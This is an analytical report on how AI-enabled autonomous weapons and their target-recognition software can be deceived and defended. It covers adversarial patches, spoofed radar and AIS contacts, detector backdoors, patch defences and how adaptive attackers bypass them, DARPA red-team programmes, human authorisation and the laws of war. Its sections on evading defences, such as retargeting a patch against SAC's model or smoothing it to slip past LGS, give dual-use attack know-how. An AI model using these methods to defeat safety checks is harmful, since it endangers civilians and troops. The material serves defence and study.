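Suppose a force launches 100 drones, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a certain decoy for a target. If the drones' errors are independent, an average of five will make this mistake, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 have the same software and view the decoy under the same conditions, so that either all of them are fooled or none are. The average is still five, but there is now a 5% chance that all 100 are fooled.

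Shared software therefore doesn't by itself raise the average number of failures. It replaces regular small losses with a small chance of losing nearly every weapon at once. A commander with spare weapons can plan for regular small losses, but a navy that fires all its missiles in one salvo may be unable to attack again if they fail.

The average does rise when the enemy learns. An enemy who discovers that a decoy works against one drone will set out more decoys like it, and every other drone with the same software will be vulnerable. If the force used several recognition programs, the discovery would help only against drones whose programs shared the weakness. A large fleet also gives the enemy more chances to find such a decoy.

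Aircraft offer a clear example of a shared fault, though not of deception. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The crossing was predictable, but testing had missed its effect on the software that all eight aircraft used.

Identical weapons can share a flaw on land as well as at sea or in the air. An army with 10,000 identical ground robots would have more copies of a flaw than a navy with 50 missiles. Ships and aircraft are more vulnerable in a different way, because a fleet may depend on only a few types of combat system, and losing one type could remove a large part of its strength.

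Weapons that communicate could pass a false target to one another, just as they could pass a false position. Work expects future weapons to share target information and coordinate their strikes after launch, so an enemy who fools one weapon in a group could misdirect the rest.

### How much harm a wrong attack does

Fewer civilians may be present at sea, which lowers the expected harm from a mistake. The CAPTOR mine is the clearest example. Work considers its risk of attacking the wrong target extremely low because there were no civilian objects deep under water, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

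The naval version of Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, whereas Centurion, the version that protects land bases, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the risk of collateral damage and wrongful attacks, which is greater on land.

American decisions about searching missiles also suggest that officials found an unsupervised search more acceptable over the sea than over land. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small airborne weapon meant to search about 62 square miles of land for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but according to Work, the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas and longer searches. The navy had already fielded the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which also searched for a target by itself. These decisions are weak evidence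 about deception, because officials were worried about mistakes of every kind and made the two decisions years apart. The anti-ship Tomahawk also never saw combat, so its record can't show whether their confidence in it was justified.

Merchant ships crowd into straits and harbours, airliners follow fixed routes, and false identity broadcasts can make either look like something else. A single wrong attack can kill hundreds of people, as the attack on Flight 655 did. So a weapon at sea could make fewer wrong attacks than a weapon on land and still cause more deaths, or make more wrong attacks but mostly hit empty decoys.

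### What a fair comparison would need

The case for a higher risk at sea and in the air rests on argument and individual incidents rather than measured rates. Boulanin and Verbruggen's catalogue records what autonomous systems can do and where they operate, but not how often anyone deceived them. Wartime cases include some successful deceptions and very few failed ones. People have little reason to record a decoy that a missile ignored or a mission on which the enemy attempted no deception.

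A fair comparison would hold the degree of human control constant. Otherwise, it might compare an unsupervised missile at sea with a supervised drone on land and attribute the difference in risk to the sea. The weapons should also be similar in cost, because an expensive missile with three sensors should be harder to fool than a cheap drone with one camera.

A study would need about 2,100 missions of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 5.4% from one of 3.6% at the usual 5% significance level. War is unlikely to provide that many. The five naval battles of 1973, for example, involved 101 missiles in total.

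Trials could answer part of the question much more cheaply. If deception works 20% of the time at sea and 40% of the time on land, about 80 attempts in each place would give the same chance of detecting the difference. A navy could fly one type of seeker against decoys over water and over land, using targets that the seeker's software recognised equally well in both places without interference. It could then repeat the trials with an operator watching, to measure how many successful deceptions people caught. Trials can't show how often a real enemy would try deception, because that depends on what the enemy has, wants to protect and expects to work.

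## Technical defences and their limits

Besides using the better seekers and signed navigation signals already described, designers can train recognition software to resist altered images, remove suspicious patches from images, compare readings from several sensors, or program the weapon to hold fire when an input looks wrong. In published tests, these defences often make the attacks they were built for less effective. Many work less well against unfamiliar attacks, and some are easy to get round once the attacker knows how they work.

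### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training reduces the loss that remains after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the rules allow. With w for the weights, x for an image and y for its correct label, the aim is to

minimise over w the average of [ max L(w, x + d, y) ],

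where L is the loss, the average covers all the training images, and the maximum covers every change d that shifts no pixel by more than ε.

Because a training program can't check every possible change to an image, it uses the gradient to find a damaging one for each image. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the model classifies the changed image correctly, and repeats the search on the adjusted model.

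The linear model that recognised a missile boat shows the gain and the price. It gave the boat a score of +1.5, and a shift of 0.02 in each of 10,000 pixels could lower that by 2. Suppose adversarial training halves the average weight to 0.005. The same shift can now lower the score by no more than

0.02 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 1.

If the boat's normal score falls to +1.2, the attack lowers it to +0.2 and the model still recognises the boat. But the normal score fell because the model no longer uses faint features that were useful in unaltered images. It may now miss a distant boat that it used to recognise, even without an attack.

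*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains classifiers of small everyday pictures to withstand attacks of several strengths. One labels 92% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 67% when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps, and 43% when the limit is 8 steps. The shift in the missile-boat example is about 5 steps.

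Adversarial training also helps detectors, but they remain easy to fool. *PBCAT* (2025) reports that computed patches left an ordinary detector with an average precision of 18% on everyday objects. Adversarial training against faint changes raised this to 31%, and adding patches to the training raised it to 38%. Training took 38 to 48 hours with patches, depending on the detector, and 26 to 34 hours without them. To succeed, the method also needed a core network that was already adversarially trained, and none was available for recent versions of YOLO. Developers who build on YOLO, as the Plymouth team did for its drone boat, would have to train one themselves.

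*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that all the adversarial training schemes it reviews for detectors lowered accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the method, as *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) shows for software that recognises a place from a photograph, which a drone could use to check its satellite position. A new training method made one model correct on 47% of attacked pictures and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by 4.6 percentage points. Plain adversarial training did better on attacked pictures only by losing 14.3 points on ordinary ones.

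According to *LipSSD* (2026), adversarial training for detectors also usually depends on a particular kind and strength of attack, which may limit its value against other attacks.

### Certified robustness and the size of a patch

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because the search for damaging changes during training may have missed a worse one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's label. In random smoothing, a well-known certified defence, the software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small deliberate change has little effect on the result because the noise is much larger.

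The size of change that the label can withstand is

R = (s / 2) × (Q(pA) − Q(pB)).

Here s is the noise level (the standard deviation of the noise added to each value), and pA and pB are the probabilities that a noisy copy receives the most common label and the second most common label. Q is the inverse normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in every value.

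With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Q gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. If the patch shifts every value by 0.5, its size is

√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43.

This is nearly 70 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover the patch. Even the same shift in all three colours of a single pixel would have a size of 0.87, which is also outside the radius. Stronger noise can't solve this, because with the same probabilities s would have to be about 34 to cover the patch. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would leave nothing in the picture recognisable.

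The guarantee doesn't cover the faint attack on the missile boat either, because a shift of 0.02 in 10,000 pixels has a size of 2. The software has to estimate pA from a sample. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all received the same label, it could certify a radius of only about 1.6 with 99.9% confidence, and a small drone has little time to classify 10,000 copies of every frame. A detector must also locate objects as well as label them, and *LipSSD* describes certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage.

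### Finding and removing patches

Many defences against patches try to find the altered part of the picture and blank it out or smooth it before the detector runs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on pictures of pedestrians, using 94 patches they had computed with full knowledge of 11 public detectors. With no defence, patches that hid people cut average precision to 31% across the detectors.

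| Defence | How it finds a patch | Average precision with the defence | Worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | A generative model picks out areas unlike normal pictures | 77% | 56% | Under 0.1 seconds |
| PAD | A large segmentation model picks out areas that don't fit the scene | 76% | 41% | About 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | A second detector looks for patches | 76% | 47% | About 0.5 seconds |
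| LGS | A filter smooths areas with sharp changes between pixels | 72% | 30% | About 0.8 seconds |
| SAC | A trained model outlines the patch | 61% | 21% | Under 0.1 seconds |

Some of these defences are too slow for a weapon. A drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour travels five kilometres in the time PAD takes to process one image.

The defences did little against patches that looked like natural pictures, but these patches were weak even without a defence. One such type left average precision at 71% when undefended, and NAPGuard raised it only to 74%. A more conspicuous type cut average precision to 37%, and NAPGuard raised it to 79%. An attacker who makes a patch look natural to escape the defence may therefore lose much of the patch's effect.

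Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from three to nine metres away. Defences that had done well in digital tests generally did well here too, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it mistook people for patches. The patches became less effective with distance, so these results provide little evidence about a drone that first sees its target from hundreds of metres away.

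Two of the 11 defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, offer guarantees against patches. With one patch in the picture, the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 was about 69% with these two defences and 87% with NutNet. ObjectSeeker needs limits on the number and size of patches to be set in advance, which an enemy could exceed, and its computing load grows exponentially with the number of patches.

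*IPG* (2025) still calls comprehensive protection against patches "an elusive goal".

### Tests by attackers who know the defence

The patches used for the results in the table were computed against the detectors alone, but an enemy who has captured a weapon may also know its defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that anyone who proposes a defence must test it with an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete by someone who knows how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends using tests against attackers who do not know the defence only as a basic check, because "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard".

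Zheng and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about the SAC defence could easily bypass it. SAC uses a trained model to find patches, and that model can be fooled too. The attacker adds a second goal to the calculation that produces the patch, so that the patch evades SAC's model as well as fooling the detector.

LGS has a different weakness: it relies on a patch having many sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and an attacker can design a smoother patch. Patch designers already penalise sharp changes, so they may need to do little more than strengthen the penalty.

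PAD held up well, which the researchers attribute to a complex model that makes the gradient hard to use. This deserves some suspicion. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats it as a red flag when knowing the defence barely helps the attacker, because the attack may be badly designed. An attacker can also do without the gradient, as the Plymouth team did when it evolved a patch by trial and error.

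*DisPatch* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a defence that removes patches with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Average precision stayed above 90% against one adaptive attack and above 84% against another. Patches designed to evade the defence were also weaker, and one undefended detector still reached about 76% against them. But the same people designed the defence and the attacks, and an outsider with more time might find a better attack.

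For detectors tested against several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the most successful attack on each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a detector on 30% of images. Either result alone suggests that the detector is right 70% of the time, but if the attacks work on different images, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 60%.

### Comparing several sensors

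Sensor fusion combines several sensors' reports into one estimate of what is present and where. If a decoy fools a radar 30% of the time and a thermal camera 30% of the time, and the two errors are independent, it fools both

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the time. But a decoy with a reflector and a heater imitates both signatures at once. If the camera is fooled in 80% of the cases in which the radar is, the figure rises to 24%, and if it is fooled in all of them, to 30%. The second sensor then adds no protection against that decoy.

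Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested the fusion of camera, radar and AIS data from recordings made by Bauza, the Plymouth team's drone boat. A separate YOLOv8 model for each of the three inputs detected vessels and other objects and gave each object a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The system then checked whether the other sensors also reported the object, whether the positions agreed, and whether the size of the radar echo fitted the ship's dimensions in the AIS message. Each successful check added a fixed amount to the score, and each failed check subtracted the same amount. Suppose the amount is 0.3 and a false AIS message for an oil tanker starts with a score of 0.7. If it fails all three checks, its score falls to zero. The system kept such objects and showed their low scores to the remote crew.

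The team measured the average squared difference between the score and the true value (1 for a real object, 0 for a false one), so lower figures are better.

| Test | Models without fusion | Fusion | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | None |
| Computed noise that creates false radar and AIS contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Patch that creates a false object for the camera | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
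| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | None |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | None |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | None |

The team tested 300 scenes without an attack, 100 with noise, and 100 with each number of false contacts. Average absolute differences followed the same pattern, and according to the team's statistical tests, the improvements were far too large to be due to chance.

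The paper's summary claims a reduction of up to 100% for spoofing. That figure applies to a single false contact, which nothing else can confirm. With three false contacts the reduction was 20%, and with five it was 29%. The researchers suggest that more contacts give the system more information to check, but this could explain only the improvement from three to five. The result with three was probably poor because false radar and AIS contacts sometimes confirmed each other. The noise attack also created both kinds at once, which may explain why fusion helped less against it than against the patch.

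Compressing the images worked better than fusion against computed noise because compression removes fine detail. But its results were less consistent, and the team warns that it can erase distant boats and buoys from the images. Adversarial training with 197 patches helped only slightly and lowered the camera model's normal accuracy.

None of the four experiments tested an attack that hides a real vessel. Walter and colleagues think fusion could help against such an attack, because radar and AIS might still reveal a ship that a patch conceals from the camera. If a warship had switched off its AIS, only the radar could reveal it.

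The attacks also targeted the recognition models rather than the checks. Earlier trials had shown that a false AIS message beside a buoy could fool a basic fusion system, so the team added the size comparison. This relies on an attacker needing an object about as large as the ship in the message, but attackers can avoid that requirement by using inflatable reflectors or Luneburg lenses.

Fusion can also lower the score of a real object. A fishing boat with no AIS and a faint radar echo could fail the same checks as a false tanker. In the test without an attack, the average error fell but the errors varied more widely, perhaps because only one sensor detected some real objects. The calculations took about 0.28 seconds instead of 0.10, though the team had not yet optimised the program.

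### Unfamiliar objects and holding fire

A weapon's software can also check whether an input resembles anything in its training data. One common method measures the distance between the features the network extracts from a new image and those it extracted from the training images, and raises an alarm when the distance is too great. This might catch a truck with zebra stripes, but the check would have to cover the whole image, because a detector that misses the truck draws no box around it.

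The main difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are disguised. The alarm goes off for 9 of the disguised objects and for about 50 (5%) of the ordinary ones. Only about 15% of the alarms are correct, and an operator may soon start to ignore them.

DetectorGuard is designed to detect patches that hide objects from a vision system. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), one part of the software estimates where objects are likely to be, and an ordinary detector draws boxes around the objects it recognises. If there is strong evidence of an object where there is no box, the system issues an attack alert. Detection is guaranteed only for certain objects and for patches within stated limits, and the alert does not identify the hidden object.

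The designers must then decide what the weapon does after an alarm. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, V the value of hitting it and H the harm of attacking something else. Firing is worthwhile only if

p × V > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (V + H).

If a wrong attack does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability that an attack is correct must exceed 95% for its expected good to outweigh its expected harm. A classifier's score is a poor estimate of that probability when the input is unlike its training data, so an alarm that detects such input should be able to block an attack even when the score is high.

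Holding fire when sensor data triggers an alarm protects bystanders, but enemy troops who discover what triggers the alarm can put it on every truck to prevent attacks. Holding fire can also endanger a ship, since an unfamiliar object closing at high speed may be a new type of missile. Referring doubtful cases to a person avoids both problems only if there is a working communications link and enough time.

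### Varied models, protected data and retraining

A single weapon can also run different types of model and compare their results. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* uses a version of this idea, looking for contradictions between the results of different tasks. Reifschneider's tests on drone boats support the approach, since his patches were much less effective against a different type of detector. But an attacker who has both models can compute a patch against both.

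Developers can protect training data by calculating a checksum, a short code that changes if a file changes, for every image and label and storing the codes on a separate computer. This would have exposed the program that the Plymouth team installed with a USB device, but it doesn't protect against scenes that an enemy staged before anyone recorded them.

*BadDet+* (2026) found that poisoned data alone was an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector. Adding more poisoned data strengthened the backdoor only modestly and badly damaged normal accuracy, which developers might notice. In January 2026, however, the paper's researchers knew of no general method designed to remove backdoors from detectors. In May, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) described further training that reduced the median success rate of backdoor attacks to below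 33% in a test on 1,000 everyday pictures. This reduction is useful, but it still leaves too many successful attacks for a weapon.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) identifies unseen patches and unseen noise as a general weakness of existing defences. Retraining on varied examples can prepare a defence for some attacks it hasn't met, but the benefit depends heavily on the defence. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their large collection, average precision against one type of patch rose from 4% to 71%, even though the collection's training part did not include that type. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18% to 22% against the same patches.

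The United States Army is trying to shorten this cycle. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that an army research centre worked with an operational unit to adapt its target-recognition software to new missions. The centre trains the software on images from varied surroundings so that it can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions, and plans a live flight test in Arizona. The report gives no error rates or update times. The training times in *PBCAT* suggest that computing alone could take two days, which is longer than a crew needs to repaint a truck, and the army would still have to check the new version and load it onto the drones.

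### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*, and the programme sought ones that would work against broad categories of attack. It produced APRICOT, a collection of pictures of printed patches, and Armory, a public testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and change the scenario (DARPA, 2021). Armory makes results easier to compare and repeat, but someone still has to invent the attack that targets a new defence.

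DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA requested $10 million for the programme for the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. A senior DARPA official called the resulting defences state of the art, which compares them with other defences but doesn't show how well they would protect a weapon.

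A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete systems instead. Most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA's *SABER* says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and calls the risks "largely unknown". The claim about operational settings is out of date if Russian troops' paint and mannequins have fooled drones, but nobody has published proof of this.

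In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), set out two nine-month exercises, one with an autonomous ground vehicle and one with a rotary-wing drone. A red team, which plays the enemy, combines physical objects, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. It tries to slow the vehicle down and to make the drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team must consider effects on multiple sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much this knowledge helps.

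The red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C),

where P is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and a, b and c are weights that add up to one. (This R has nothing to do with the radius in random smoothing.) Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P = 0.5, and that T = 0.4, C = 0.3 and the three weights are equal. R is then 2.5. If the team halves the preparation time, R rises to 3 although the vehicle goes no slower. That is a sensible feature, because an enemy will use a quick and cheap attack more often, but anyone who reads the results will need the separate figures as well as the total.

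BAE Systems received a contract for about $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA has not yet published results from the exercises. The results should provide much better evidence about drones than pictures of pedestrians do, but neither exercise includes a ship or an anti-ship missile.

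## Human authorisation, testing and the law

No technical defence catches every deception, so armed forces also rely on people to approve attacks or call them off. A human check is useful because people and recognition programs tend to make different mistakes. But a person who sees only the program's output will probably repeat its mistake.

### What an operator can and cannot catch

The philosopher David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that adversarial attacks on military AI are likely but need not be destabilising, because they rarely fool people. He says someone working with the system can recognise the attack and correct the result. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, also treat the operator as a "fail-safe". Their title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to a picture of a school bus made a model label it an ostrich,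 though a person would still see a bus.

Human authorisation helps guard against deception when the operator sees the picture. Someone watching a drone's video will recognise a striped lorry as a lorry, and may notice that a roadside machine-gunner never moves. The operator's check mainly prevents wrong attacks and does little to find targets that the software has missed.

A false radar track is hard to catch. The operator of an air-defence system usually sees a symbol with a speed, height and course that software has calculated from radar echoes. If an enemy transmitter produced those echoes, studying the symbol for longer won't help. The operator needs information that the enemy hasn't influenced, such as a camera image, data from a second radar elsewhere or a pilot's answer by radio.

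Knowledge of the wider situation can sometimes make up for a missing sensor. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile attack after satellites picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than a handful of missiles. However, an enemy planning a deception will try to make it fit the operator's expectations.

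A successful check therefore depends on several conditions at once. Let v be the chance that the operator has information the deception hasn't corrupted, l the chance that the radio link works, t the chance that there is enough time, and d the chance that the operator then recognises the deception and stops the attack. If each chance already assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the share of deceptions caught is v × l × t × d. With invented values,

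0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 40%.

Most deceptions get through, even though none of the four values looks alarming. If a radar track is false and there is no second source of information, v is zero, so a perfect link and unlimited time don't help.

### What weakens the check

An enemy can lower several of these values at once. It can jam the link just before a decoy appears, and a mass attack leaves less time for each decision. Catch rates measured in an exercise without jamming will therefore be too high.

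Supervising many weapons has a similar effect. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each requests approval every ten minutes, the operator receives 120 requests an hour and has an average of 30 seconds for each. Drones that reach the same convoy will probably send their requests together, leaving the operator much less time to review each one.

Undue trust in the machine is harder to correct because the machine is usually right. If 98 of every 100 targets the software proposes are genuine and two are decoys, an operator who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time. A more careful operator who rejects 90% of the decoys, but also 5% of the genuine targets, is right 94.9% of the time. A commander who judges operators by overall accuracy will therefore prefer the first, even though that operator approves every decoy.

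Danks describes systems in which a program on the sensor picks out unusual objects and forwards only those, so the original image may no longer exist when a person wants to check it. He was writing about intelligence and surveillance, but a drone that saves radio bandwidth by sending only a label and coordinates would create the same problem.

Designers could require the software to explain its choices, though Danks notes that this may rule out some of the best-performing models. An enemy can also attack the explanation. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which a slightly altered picture of a truck still received the label "truck", but the explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An operator who saw that explanation might reject a correct identification.

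Danks worries more about leaders who keep full control of their weapons but act on a false picture of events than about direct attacks on a weapon's decisions. His extreme case is a decision about nuclear weapons based on more sensor data than people can review. Ordinary deception has always posed this risk, but attacks on AI can produce errors that no human analyst would make, and their timing and effects are hard to predict.

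### Two errors that nobody planned

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter, even though their data on it was largely correct and showed it climbing. The aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings, several of which went out on a military frequency that airliners did not monitor. The captain had roughly four minutes to decide. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

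The Patriot losses of 2003 began with classification errors by the system. On 23 March a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes on radars. The battery received no valid identification signal from the aircraft, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April a similar error, in which a ballistic missile falsely appeared on the screen, led to the death of an American F/A-18 pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

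Supporters of autonomy can cite the Vincennes, where software that followed the recorded climb might have held fire. But the ship's system didn't decide whether the aircraft was hostile, so its correct data don't prove that it would have decided correctly. Supporters of human control can cite the captain of the Sides, who judged the same aircraft more accurately, and Patriot's misclassifications, but they have to explain why the people at the Patriot batteries didn't prevent the losses.

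Both cases suggest that a person checking a weapon's decision needs independent information and enough time to use it. An enemy could try to recreate the conditions by producing a false track like the one the Patriot crew saw, or by staging an attack that makes a ship's crew expect a second one.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is deliberately flexible, and a commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without approving each target. A weapon can therefore comply even if nobody is in a position to recognise a decoy.

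The rules on testing deal with deception more directly, requiring weapons to work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons must also complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or ask an operator. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the directive as requiring that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways.

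These are sensible requirements, but a test can include only the countermeasures that the testers think of. If a seeker rejects a certain decoy in all of n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. The result does not apply to a different decoy, which an adaptive adversary would build. The rule on breaking off also has a gap, because a weapon with a spoofed position can leave its permitted area while its software calculates that it is still inside.

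The directive also requires weapons to be retested after their operating state changes, including through machine learning. This protects against a retrained model that recognises painted trucks but has started to mark civilian ones as targets. Retesting also slows the response to a new paint pattern, and commanders under attack may want to skip it.

The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve covered weapons before development and again before fielding. Many semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and mines are entirely exempt from the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers.

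### Whether the 2023 text still stands

The 2023 text is the latest published version, but it may not remain in force for long. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new text seems to have been published. The Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the new version, since it changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it.

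The memorandum tells agencies to speed up deployment by removing unnecessary barriers and to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but also to make sure that systems are robust, reliable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside intended operating conditions, which would cover many deceptions. Open-source models make this somewhat harder to achieve, because an enemy can study them too.

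A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting American or allied troops or local civilians. The aim would be to make host countries withdraw the right to use their bases or airspace, and a single wrong attack could be enough. Gallego offers no evidence that any country has planned this, but he asks whether the Pentagon has studied it.

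The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present. But if a person only monitored attacks instead of approving each one, losing the link to that person would no longer stop an attack.

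An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, suggests that practice falls short of policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials on 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The sample is small and includes projects that aren't weapons. But monitoring is especially important against deception, because repeated failures are often the first sign that an enemy has found a weakness.

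### Permitted ruses and prohibited perfidy

International law allows most of the deceptions that armies and navies use. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war, including camouflage and decoys. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a ban on killing or wounding by treachery.

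A dummy tank invites attack by making the enemy believe that a lawful target is present, which abuses no protection, whereas a red cross on an ammunition truck abuses a sign that soldiers must respect. If armies regularly misused the red cross this way, soldiers would begin to doubt real ambulances.

| Deception | Likely legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage net or stripes on an army truck | Permitted ruse | The truck claims no protection |
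| Dummy tank or inflatable decoy ship | Permitted ruse | It imitates a lawful target |
| Red cross on an ammunition truck | Prohibited | It misuses the emblem, even if nobody attacks from the truck |
| Armed boat that poses as a fishing vessel in order to kill | Perfidy | It feigns civilian status and betrays the enemy's restraint |
| Warship that poses as a merchant ship to avoid detection | Probably permitted until it attacks | Naval custom tolerates some false identities |
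| Military aircraft that transmits an airliner's identity | Prohibited, according to the San Remo Manual | Aircraft may not feign civilian status |

The San Remo Manual of 1994 is a restatement of the law of naval warfare by legal experts, not a treaty. It lets warships use some disguises, but they may never pose as hospital ships or as passenger ships carrying civilians, or attack under a false flag. Its rule for military aircraft is stricter, so repainting a destroyer to look like a container ship might be lawful, but making a bomber's transponder imitate an airliner's would not be.

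### Signs that only a machine can read

A pattern could make a recognition model label an army truck as an ambulance while a person sees only odd paint. Article 37 refers to an adversary's belief, and software has no beliefs, so on a narrow reading the pattern remains a ruse rather than perfidy.

A broader reading seems more convincing. People programmed the weapon to spare ambulances because the law requires it, so anyone who uses the pattern exploits their respect for that rule, even if the programmers never see the truck. The law also protects some signals that people read only through instruments. An annex to the protocol provides for radio signals and electronic identification by medical aircraft, and Article 38 forbids their improper use, so a false medical transponder code is unlawful.

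The pattern's effect and its user's intention would both matter. Paint that stops the detector from detecting anything works like camouflage. Painting a truck with a pattern designed to produce the label "ambulance" comes much closer to perfidy if the crew then opens fire and kills someone. Troops who improvised a pattern that happened to produce the same label would lack the necessary intent, at least until they learned why it worked.

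Article 37 also leaves a gap for attacks on machines. If soldiers use the pattern to get past an autonomous sentry gun and destroy it without hurting anyone, the article's ban would not apply, because they have not killed, injured or captured an adversary. Using a red cross or another protected signal would still be unlawful.

### Duties when a weapon is easy to deceive

An attacker's legal duties still apply when the enemy uses ruses. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, take precautions to limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if they learn that the target is protected. States must also review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

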